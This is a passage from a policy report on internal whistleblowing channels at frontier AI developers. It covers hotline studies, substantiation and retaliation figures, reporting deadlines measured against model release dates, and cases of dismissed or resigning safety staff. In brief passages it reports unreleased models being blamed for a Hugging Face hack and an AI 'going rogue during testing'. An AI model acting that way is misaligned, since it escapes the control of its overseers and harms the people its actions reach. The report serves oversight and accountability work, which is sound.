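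Gallup found a similar balance among witnesses who stayed silent, of whom 22% thought nobody would act and 20% feared retaliation. Companies tend to advertise anonymity and promises of protection, which address only the fear of retaliation. An employee who expects to be ignored needs evidence that earlier reports led to action, such as a short account of a test that the company repeated after a colleague questioned it. A developer could publish such accounts internally without naming anyone, though people on a small team might still guess who raised the concern.

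In England's health service, too, more staff feel safe raising a concern than expect their employer to address it. An outside operator or ombudsperson who owns the channel can do a lot to reduce the fear of speaking up. But only an owner with influence over releases, likely a manager or director, can do much about the expectation that concerns won't be addressed.

### What is known about AI staff

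Evidence about AI developers' own staff is limited. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders, including contractors, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their companies' internal reporting systems. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Others suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or might be a trap.

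AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed or surveyed. People who talk to a group that supports whistleblowers are likely to trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so what AIWI found among "a large share" of them may be much less common among all staff. AIWI also collected this material before it launched its campaign for published policies in July 2025. Since then, OpenAI has rewritten its policy, Anthropic has published one, and California has begun to require a channel. Staff may know more now, though publishing a policy doesn't ensure that they read it.

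The answers are useful mainly for the problems they identify. A law against dismissal offers little comfort to an employee who expects to miss a promotion or lose interesting work, because it is hard to prove why a manager gave a project to someone else. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. Employees at that company could have attracted suspicion just by learning how to report. The remedy is to train everyone, so that attendance doesn't suggest an employee is planning to report something.

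Staff at Ethisphere's client companies seem better informed. Eighty-three percent knew that their employer had a policy against retaliation, and 14% of witnesses who stayed silent said they had not known whom to contact. The comparison is unfair to AI developers, since companies that pay to have their culture measured have probably spent years explaining their policies. But it suggests that companies can fairly easily teach staff about the channel, and that some distrust remains even after they do.

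A developer could measure how much its staff trust its internal channels in a few weeks by having an outside firm survey them all anonymously. The survey could ask whether they know how to report a safety concern, would feel safe doing so, and think anyone would act. The health service asks its staff similar questions every year and publishes the answers, but no frontier developer does.

### How much the choice of owner matters

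For a typical witness to misconduct, who owns the channel seems to matter less than how managers behave. Of every 100 witnesses in Ethisphere's 2024 data, about 50 reported what they saw. About 30 of these told their manager, and at most 11 used a helpline, a web portal, the board or an ombudsperson. A new owner for the formal channel would at first affect only those 11 and any of the 50 silent witnesses it persuaded to report.

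Employees also trust the people they know. In the same data, 87% believed that their own manager would follow the policy against retaliation, but only 77% believed that the organisation would enforce it. Ethisphere's 2025 report found that employees whose managers regularly discussed ethics with them were 30 points more likely to report misconduct and 43 points more likely to believe the organisation would act. Good managers probably work in good companies, so the conversations alone can't explain the whole difference. Still, the differences are large, whereas the experiments on outside operators gave conflicting results about which choice is better.

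More employees stay silent because they fear retaliation or think reporting is pointless than because they don't know where to go. The channel's owner can change this only through how it handles reports. A compliance officer known for getting tests repeated would probably attract more concerns than a board committee that never replies. Employees can't observe an owner's independence directly, but they can see whether a colleague who complained about a test still has interesting work and whether the company repeated the test.

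Who owns the channel matters much more when the manager has already rejected the concern. In Ethisphere's data, 34% of witnesses who stayed silent gave the seniority of the person involved as a reason. The evaluator with twelve days left told her manager, as most people do, and her manager disagreed. Her formal report would go to the executive who approved the release. Kinder managers and better training would come too late to help her. If her report went to someone who had not approved the release and could reopen the decision, she would have a good reason to send it.

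## Whether reports are investigated and reporters protected

An employee who reports a concern needs someone to investigate it and needs protection from retaliation. Companies seldom publish evidence on either point, but hotline vendors, lawyers and a few academics have collected some. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary misconduct at large companies, most of them American.

### Testing hotlines with invented complaints

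Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested hotlines directly by sending four kinds of complaint to nearly 250 large American companies and recording what happened.

ProMarket, a blog on business and competition, describes the design from an earlier draft. Soltes chose the companies at random from 685 in two stock indices. He made the complaints plausible enough to deserve an investigation but too vague to accuse any real person.

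- A local council member had asked to use a company car park for an event at a nearby school.
- A supervisor had suggested delaying payment of some invoices to protect the quarterly budget.
- A colleague had appeared in a Facebook photo from a white-supremacist rally.
- A supervisor was penalising an employee, who avoided alcohol for religious reasons, for not going out drinking with clients.

One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong web page. Some of these faults would have prevented a report. About 10% of the companies did not respond promptly.

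Most companies sensibly replied by asking for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer without investigating. ProMarket also states that 52% of the companies that received the car park complaint approved the politician's request, though this is presumably 52% of those that gave a definite answer, since so few did. Another 33 companies discouraged people from reporting anonymously, and one hotline described as anonymous accepted emails only from company accounts.

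The experiment tested whether companies received a report and how they first reacted. It couldn't test how well they investigated, because there was no real misconduct to find. A hotline can answer promptly and still achieve nothing. Soltes gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, whose officers did nothing after numerous hotline reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts.

An AI developer's board could easily copy the method by having an outsider submit a made-up concern about a weak safety test every few months. The outsider would then check who received it, how long they took to reply and whether they misfiled it as a workload complaint.

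### How many reports investigators uphold

The substantiation rate is the share of closed reports that investigators found to be at least partly true. In NAVEX's data for 2025, the median organisation's rate was 44%, down from 46% the year before. The rate varied a lot depending on how people submitted their reports.

| Type of report | Substantiation rate in the median organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|
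| Named | 50% |
| Anonymous | About 34% |
| Telephone hotline | 33% |
| Web form | 39% |
| Other routes, such as managers, email and letters | 60% |

Anonymous reports are confirmed less often, partly because investigators can't easily ask the reporters for details. The gap may be larger than it appears in the table, because NAVEX leaves out reports that companies closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often. Still, about a third of the anonymous reports that investigators could resolve were at least partly right, so a channel owner who ignored them would miss many real problems.

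Anonymity doesn't explain all the differences between routes. People are more likely to withhold their names on a web form than on the telephone, yet investigators uphold more web reports, possibly because a form gives people time to set out the facts. The 60% for other routes may be too high, because managers probably log the concerns they already believe and forget some of the others.

The share of reports that investigators uphold also varies with the subject. Across all the reports in NAVEX's data, they upheld 69% of those about product quality and safety, up from 46% in 2022, but only 32% of those about discrimination. The 69% figure is encouraging for concerns about AI models, but investigators can often check a faulty product against a specification, and a safety test may not have one.

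The measure doesn't suit safety judgements anyway, because an investigator often can't call them true or false. For these, a developer would do better to count how often a report led to a new test, a changed decision or a written explanation.

Upholding a report doesn't ensure a useful response. In 2025, organisations took no action on 13.7% of the reports they upheld, the lowest share in five years. They disciplined someone in about a third of cases and reviewed or changed a policy in only 7.1%. Favouring discipline over policy changes may suit expense fraud, but a developer that found a weak biological test would usually need to change the test, and disciplining the testers could discourage others from admitting faults. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action on 35.9% of the reports they upheld, so smaller developers may also be more likely to leave problems unaddressed.

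### How long investigations take

The median organisation took 28 days to close a typical case in 2025, up from 21 days the year before. At one organisation in ten, the typical case took more than 88 days. NAVEX suggests possible causes of the increase, including staff cuts, more complicated cases and new AI tools whose output people have to check, but its data can't show which matter.

Named reports closed only a few days faster than anonymous ones. Cases about product quality and safety took a median of 36 days, up from 20, and bribery cases took 68. According to NAVEX's regional figures, the median rose from 19 days to 26 in North America but fell in other regions, where investigations still take longer.

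Even these figures may be too low. Depending on the subject, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of cases on the day they arrived. Some of those were simple, but NAVEX warns that companies often mark a case as closed when they pass it to another department, which may still be investigating. An employee could therefore wait months for an answer on a case recorded as closed within a day.

If her employer worked at the median speed, the evaluator with twelve days before release would get her answer 16 days after the release. Companies can work faster when they regard a case as urgent. They close reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property in a median of 16 days, which would still be too slow for her.

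### Why more reports can mean a healthier company

A company may receive no reports because it hasn't told its staff that the channel exists, so a low count doesn't show that the channel works. Directors may still be tempted to judge a channel by how few reports it receives. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, researchers who had talked to compliance officers wrote that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports.

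The number of reports is roughly the number of problems multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. A company with 100 problems whose staff report a tenth of them gets 10 reports, while a company with 40 problems whose staff report half of them gets 20. A director who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the second company had more problems.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data, from NAVEX, did not include the text of the reports. The study measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, faced fewer material lawsuits (those large enough to matter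 to investors) and paid less to resolve them.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes its authors' 2018 draft, based on more than 900 companies. When two companies differed by one standard deviation in their use of internal reporting systems, a fairly ordinary difference, the more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements in the following year. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

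The correlation doesn't prove that heavier hotline use reduces legal bills, though managers who hear about problems early could plausibly fix them before anyone sues. Companies that use their hotlines more are also older and more profitable. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* reports that companies use them less when they are growing fast or have weak governance or weak internal controls. Good management could therefore explain both the heavier hotline use and the smaller legal bills. The researchers controlled for size and some other differences, but nobody can measure everything that makes a company well run.

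*Strength in Numbers* (2018), a white paper from NAVEX Global, which sells the hotlines, lists fewer reports to outside authorities among the benefits of an active system. Stubben and Welch wrote that they found no evidence of this. A developer shouldn't expect a good internal channel to keep its staff from going to a regulator.

The results also can't show who should own a channel. Stubben and Welch compared companies by how much they used their systems, not by whether compliance staff, directors or outsiders ran them. More than half of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Much of the legal benefit may have come from settling disputes between colleagues, which would be weak evidence that companies heed warnings about dangerous products.

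A developer also should not compare its number of reports with the average for all companies, because reporting rates vary by industry. In the white paper's figures for 2004 to 2016, computer companies received 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees and utilities received 26.01. A developer can learn more from the trend in its own reports, especially if it also surveys staff about the problems they didn't report.

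### What retaliation figures measure

Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data for 2025. This figure doesn't measure the share of reporters who suffered retaliation, because someone whose employer punished her for using a hotline has little reason to use it again and may resign or hire a lawyer instead.

Companies upheld only 16% of the retaliation complaints they resolved, down from 18% in 2024, and took a median of 35 days to close them. Some employees probably blame retaliation for decisions that had other causes. But retaliation is also hard to prove, and a company investigating whether it broke its own promise not to retaliate has a reason to accept the manager's account.

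Regional differences suggest that the low rate of upheld retaliation complaints isn't inevitable. According to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, organisations in Europe upheld 32% of these complaints in 2024, those in the Asia-Pacific region 28% and those in North America 17%. European investigators may be more thorough, or European employees may complain only when they have stronger cases, but the figures don't show which.

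A company's first conclusion about a report can also be wrong. In November 2016, employees of MiMedx, an American medical company, reported that it was inflating its revenue by "channel stuffing", or pushing more stock onto customers than they needed. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* recounts that the company denied the allegations and sued two employees. A later internal investigation confirmed the misconduct, and MiMedx had to correct its accounts. Anyone counting outcomes in 2016 would have recorded the allegation as false and probably recorded no retaliation.

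The guardians' figures from England's health service have gaps, but they are a better measure of harm because they show how many of the people who raised concerns said they had suffered for it.

### The claim that most whistleblowers start inside

According to the 2021 fiscal year report of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about 60% of that year's whistleblower award winners were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. Of those insiders, more than 75% had raised their concerns internally or knew that a supervisor or compliance officer was already aware of the violation. People who write about whistleblowing often cite this figure as if three-quarters of all award winners had reported internally first.

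Insiders who met that description therefore made up about 45% of all award winners (0.6 × 0.75). Some of them may never have reported internally, because the SEC also counted people who only understood that the right person already knew about the problem.

The share was higher in earlier years, when more than 80% of insiders who won awards had first dealt with the matter internally, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Soltes gives 83% from the SEC's 2018 report, but describes it as the share of everyone who reported to the SEC's hotline. The agency published such figures only for award winners.

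Nobody can update the number because the SEC has stopped publishing it. *Going Darker*, a law review article, explains that the SEC dropped it from its annual report for 2022 after including it every year since the early days of the programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) doesn't give it either.

Award winners are also an unusual group. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, 12,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 48 people. Winners must have supplied information that led to a successful case, and the SEC may pay them more if they used an internal channel. The old figure is still decent evidence that many insiders with a serious complaint try their employer first, but it can't show what share of all reporters do so or what happened to the people whose employers fixed the problem.

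### The claim that internal reporters suffer most retaliation

The second claim, that more than 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally, comes from a working paper announced in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). The law firm represents whistleblowers, and its founding partner, Stephen Kohn, led the research. He also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to be wary of internal channels.

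For *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues collected published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. In 102 cases, the record made clear how the employee had reported. Of these, 91% involved retaliation for internal reporting alone, 5% for reporting to the government alone and 4% for both. In 19 cases there was a ruling of illegal retaliation, and 18 of those employees had reported only internally.

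Eighteen out of 19 is 95%, which is probably where AIWI got its statement that internal reporters account for 95% of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC". Kohn and colleagues took their cases from published decisions, so the figure shouldn't be treated as the SEC's own.

Kohn and colleagues conclude from the counts that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation". The counts may well be right, but they include only people who ended up in a legal case, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people used each route.

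Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem: 950 start internally, 50 go straight to a regulator, and each has a 10% risk of retaliation. Internal reporters would then account for about 95 of the 100 expected retaliation cases, even though both routes are equally risky.

If *s* is the share of reporters who use the internal route, and *a* and *b* are the risks of retaliation on the internal and external routes, then the share of retaliation cases that involve internal reporters is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, this reduces to *s*, so the share of cases shows only which route is more popular.

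One can work the same formula backwards from Kohn and colleagues' figures. There were about 18 internal cases for every external one, excluding the few people who used both routes. The risk this implies depends on how many people used each route.

| Share of reporters using only the internal route | Implied risk of the internal route, compared with the external one |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 6 times as high |
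| 90% | About twice as high |
| 95% | About the same |
| 98% | About a third as high |

Any of these rows could be true. The lower rows are perhaps more realistic, because most employees who report misconduct tell their manager, but no one has counted. The sample has only about five purely external cases, so two or three more would change the result a lot. Published decisions also leave out everyone who settled, resigned quietly or never sued.

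A better reason to think that reporting outside may be safer is secrecy. According to Courthouse News, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the SEC must protect whistleblowers' identities, so employers will often not know that someone has contacted it. An employer can't deliberately punish a report it doesn't know about, and this could explain part of the shortage of external cases. Secrecy would also help an internal reporter if the channel's owner kept her name from the people who decide on her pay and projects.

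An employee choosing a route should treat the 90% figure as a warning that internal reporting can go badly wrong, not as an estimate of her own risk. To compare the routes fairly, researchers would have to follow similar people who used different ones and record what happened to their jobs.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Soltes's experiment directly supports sending test reports, since his complaints exposed faults that the companies had not noticed or not fixed. The evidence for other safeguards is weaker.

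One step is making sure that managers read reports and gather more information. NAVEX Global's white paper on Stubben and Welch's draft says that companies whose managers did this more had even fewer lawsuits. Again, better-run companies may simply do more of everything. But a developer could easily record who first opened each safety report and when, and give directors the record.

Another is keeping in touch with anonymous reporters. The share of anonymous reports where the reporter returned to the system rose by five percentage points in 2025, and NAVEX noted a slight rise in the substantiation rate for anonymous reports. Two small changes in the same year are weak evidence that contact helps substantiate reports, but investigators can obviously do more when reporters answer their questions.

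There is a good argument for checking on reporters after a case closes, because a manager who wants revenge can wait for the next promotion round. There is little evidence, though, that these checks reduce retaliation. OpenAI may check after 30 to 45 days in some misconduct cases, which is too early to catch this kind of delayed retaliation. A developer with a dozen safety reports a year could have someone outside the reporter's management line compare her pay, ratings and assignments with her colleagues' after six months and again after a year. This would work only for people who gave their names, and the channel's owner should explain that trade-off before an employee decides whether to stay anonymous.

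The case for appeals is similar. The MiMedx investigation shows that a second review can reverse the first conclusion, but not how often that happens. CIRAS, the British transport scheme, lets a dissatisfied worker put further questions to the company, and a developer could start with something equally simple. A director or auditor who had no part in the first decision could review the file within two days. The developer should then record how many decisions changed. If none did, an outside auditor could read a few files to find out whether the first decisions were sound or the appeals were a formality.

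Publishing outcomes ought to help counter the common belief that reporting is pointless, but it can't make managers respond to concerns. In England's health service, staff became less confident that employers would act, even though the National Guardian's Office published detailed figures for years. Publication did let everyone see that confidence was falling, whereas no one can tell whether the same is happening at AI developers.

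### What AI developers have published

In December 2025, AIWI knew of no AI company that had published figures on how staff used its reporting channel or what came of their reports. Anthropic had promised in its policy to measure compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer. So far, Anthropic is not known to have published the results, only to have shared some information informally.

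Outsiders therefore can't calculate even a substantiation rate for a frontier developer. They also can't tell whether a company that receives few safety reports has few problems or has staff who are afraid to report them.

To fill the gap, a developer would do better to publish counts than percentages. It could report how many safety concerns arrived by each route, how many led to a new test or a changed decision, how many got an answer before the release in question, and how many of the people who raised them reported harm during the following year. Percentages would be a poor measure because a single developer may receive so few reports about models. If it upheld five out of 12, its rate would be 42%, and upholding one more would raise it to 50%. If even the counts could identify someone, several developers could give their figures to an outside body to publish together.

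The people who run a channel shouldn't be the only ones to count its results. They could raise the substantiation rate by marking weak cases as lacking information, or shorten closing times by passing cases to another team. Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could check a sample of closed files against the published numbers, including files on concerns that the company chose not to classify as investigations.

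## Whether a channel would catch frontier model risks early

A company that takes a month to investigate expense fraud can still dismiss the culprit and recover some of the money. A warning about a model may lose most of its value in that time, because the company may already have released the model or started using it for its own research.

### Why model risk differs from fraud

A concern about a model is usually a forecast, whereas a fraud investigator looks for something that has already happened and usually finds records of it. If a model scores low on a test of weapons knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, and the score doesn't show which. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, so an investigator has no agreed standard to settle the question.

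Few people can give a second opinion on a frontier model's safety tests, whereas any competent accountant can check a set of books. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world have designed a serious biological test for a frontier model, and many of them work for the model's developer or its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, compliance staff who wanted an expert view on a biological test would probably have to ask someone who works for Jain.

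A late report can still be useful if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. If a developer has published a model's weights, however, it can't take them back.

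The danger can also begin before release. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An engineer who doubts that a test environment can contain a model needs an answer before the test starts, whatever the release date.

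### Reporting deadlines against real release dates

OpenAI's Astra model shows how slow the existing deadlines are. In August 2026 the company slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. The table compares what OpenAI did with the deadlines that would have applied if an employee had filed a report about Astra's safeguards on August 7, the day the article appeared.

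| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Deadline for a report filed on August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | | OpenAI's target for acknowledging a misconduct report |
| August 14 | | EU deadline for acknowledging a report |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run it had paused | |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 6 | | OpenAI's 30-day update on a misconduct report |
| September 7 | | California's first monthly update |
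| September 30 | | California's report to directors, if the company uses calendar quarters |
| Around October 1 | Shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| November 14 | | EU deadline for feedback |

The release dates and the restart come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and a separate OpenAI post on preparing the model. Before the release, the employee could have counted only on an acknowledgement. Her first update would have been due three days after the release, and only if compliance staff treated her report as misconduct, since OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. These are the slowest responses the rules allow, and a company that took the report seriously could answer much sooner.

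Astra's delay gave the company an unusually long time to respond. The independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, which means the gaps between them averaged about 16 days at most. At that pace, a developer would release one or two models before a 30-day update fell due, and five or six between quarterly reports. Some might be variants that share safety tests, so a report too late for one model could still be in time for the next.

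Competitors' launches make it harder for a developer to wait. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI executive who was asked for two more weeks of testing would have known what rivals were offering customers in the meantime.

### What an urgent route would need

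A developer could keep its ordinary deadlines for most reports and add a faster route for disputes about a decision that is days away. The faster route would need a duty officer, deadlines measured in hours, and someone who can delay a launch.

The duty officer would be on call every day, including weekends, and would need to know enough about evaluations to recognise a serious flaw. The job should rotate among people who had no part in approving the model. The form should ask when the disputed decision takes effect, because the officer can't otherwise tell which reports are urgent. A reasonable timetable might be:

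- Within four hours, the duty officer acknowledges the report and asks any essential questions.
- Within 24 hours, the officer and an expert who didn't work on the test check the main factual claim against the logs.
- Within 48 hours, someone with authority over the launch delays it or writes down why not, and sends the reasons to the chair of the board's safety committee.

The evaluator with twelve days left would have her answer on the second day, leaving ten days to run a better biological test. If the answer was no, she would still have time to go to a regulator.

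Companies can delay launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. But a failed test gives executives a clear reason to stop, while an employee who thinks the test is too weak is asking them to stop a model that passed.

It is less clear who could delay a release if executives refused to. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without executives' approval. One option is to let the chair of the board's safety committee order a single hold of up to three days, which only the full board could extend.

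The obvious objection is that anyone who disliked a product could try to delay its release, which would be costly. Suppose a three-day hold costs $30 million. Counting only money, the hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. Most vague worries wouldn't meet that threshold, but a confirmed report that testers gave the model no software tools might, and the possibility of deaths would justify acting on a lower probability. The company could also reduce the cost by releasing the model to a few trusted customers while it investigates.

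### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In the best-known case of an AI researcher taking a specific concern to directors, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and research secrets. He worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

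On a podcast in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few senior leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to some directors. He said that executives were very unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* adds that Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him his security memo was why it fired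 him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI fired him. By his account, directors heard the concern early enough to ask executives about it, and the problem was how he was treated afterward. A board-run hotline might have let directors ask the same questions without naming him, but it would have helped less once colleagues had read the memo and knew he wrote it.

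### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter to AI companies in general. Their main complaint about the law was that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee on its board.

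The signatories wanted better rules and did not allege that a particular model was about to cause harm, so the letter can't show whether a channel would have caught such a model. California later adopted part of their idea by protecting some reports of catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If he was right, the company was weakening a source of early warning that doesn't depend on a reporting channel, because published research lets outside experts check a concern long before anyone makes a complaint.

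### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. He sued in June 2026. A few months after his dismissal, people's use of Grok to digitally undress others caused a global uproar. His claims remain allegations, and he may not have warned about that particular misuse, but by his account he raised safety concerns before the uproar and they went no further than his supervisors.

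Ryan Beiermeister opposed OpenAI's planned erotica feature and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation before the company fired her in January 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI denies that it fired her because of her objections. Her seniority already gave her access to the people making the decision.

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

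Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They say that they had followed the working norms of the time, when the company encouraged safety staff to draw on independent experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

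The fired OpenAI employees told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. It responded to their letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers its reply to their claim that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

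Nobody outside the dispute knows exactly what information the researchers shared, and a developer has good reason to control details of its models. But the case shows a gap in OpenAI's reporting policy. The policy protects employees who go to "an outside authority", such as a regulator or Congress, and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An independent testing organisation isn't an authority, so an engineer who wants an outside expert's opinion before a launch needs permission, possibly from the manager who disagrees with her.

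A developer could solve this by approving a few outside experts in advance, signing confidentiality agreements with them, and letting any safety employee consult them without asking permission. This arrangement would also protect the company, because staff would know which conversations it allowed.

### Speaking together and in public

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

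Signing in such numbers gives people some of the protection that anonymity gives a single reporter, because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of its researchers. But the letter has to be general enough for all of them to accept, so it couldn't specify which test a company should repeat. A compliance team couldn't have resolved it either, since one developer can't arrange for its competitors to slow down. The letter shows that many insiders held a concern that no company's channel could have settled, so it is poor evidence that internal channels failed.

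Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was similar. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any equity. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he feared the pressure to race would lead developers to skip steps in oversight, but that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. An internal investigator would therefore have had no incident to examine yet.

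David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a more specific criticism when he resigned in October. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, and wrote in The Atlantic that it was not taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next. Constantin reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that Jain, the head of safety, said OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. That decision does not rule out Robinson's criticism, since a company can stop one unsafe launch and still work too fast.

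The people who spoke to Mills in November feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

None of these cases is a documented example of an anonymous report stopping or changing a release. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because a company that fixes a problem quietly has no reason to announce it, and the employee has no reason to go to the press. The public cases come disproportionately from people the company ignored, dismissed or failed to persuade. They do suggest that insiders often see problems early but have a harder time getting an independent answer and keeping their jobs.

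### How nuclear regulators handle dissent

Engineering organisations have procedures for disagreements where nobody has broken a rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two for its own staff, separate from the system for allegations from plant workers.

An NRC engineer who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to concur and write down the reasons, and managers must respond before they issue the document. If the disagreement concerns an established position, the engineer can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A senior manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the decision, and the engineer can propose candidates for one of the seats. The manager decides after the panel reports, and the engineer can appeal that decision to the top of the agency.

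Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed such an opinion in July 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its operator could show it was safe. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. He got independent reviewers and written reasons that the public could read, but the process took 14 months.

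Some NRC staff who used these procedures have said in surveys that doing so hurt their careers. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers bypassed the procedures and petitioned the NRC as private citizens to make plants fix a flaw in their power supplies. They may have expected a petition to carry more weight than an internal filing.

An AI developer should first copy the refusal to concur, because it adds almost no time. Each evaluator would sign the results of a safety test or attach a short dissent, and whoever approves the release would receive the results and any dissents. An executive could still approve the model, but couldn't later claim ignorance of the objection. A three-person panel that includes a member proposed by the dissenter would also suit safety judgements, if it reported in three days instead of several months.

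### NASA after the Columbia accident
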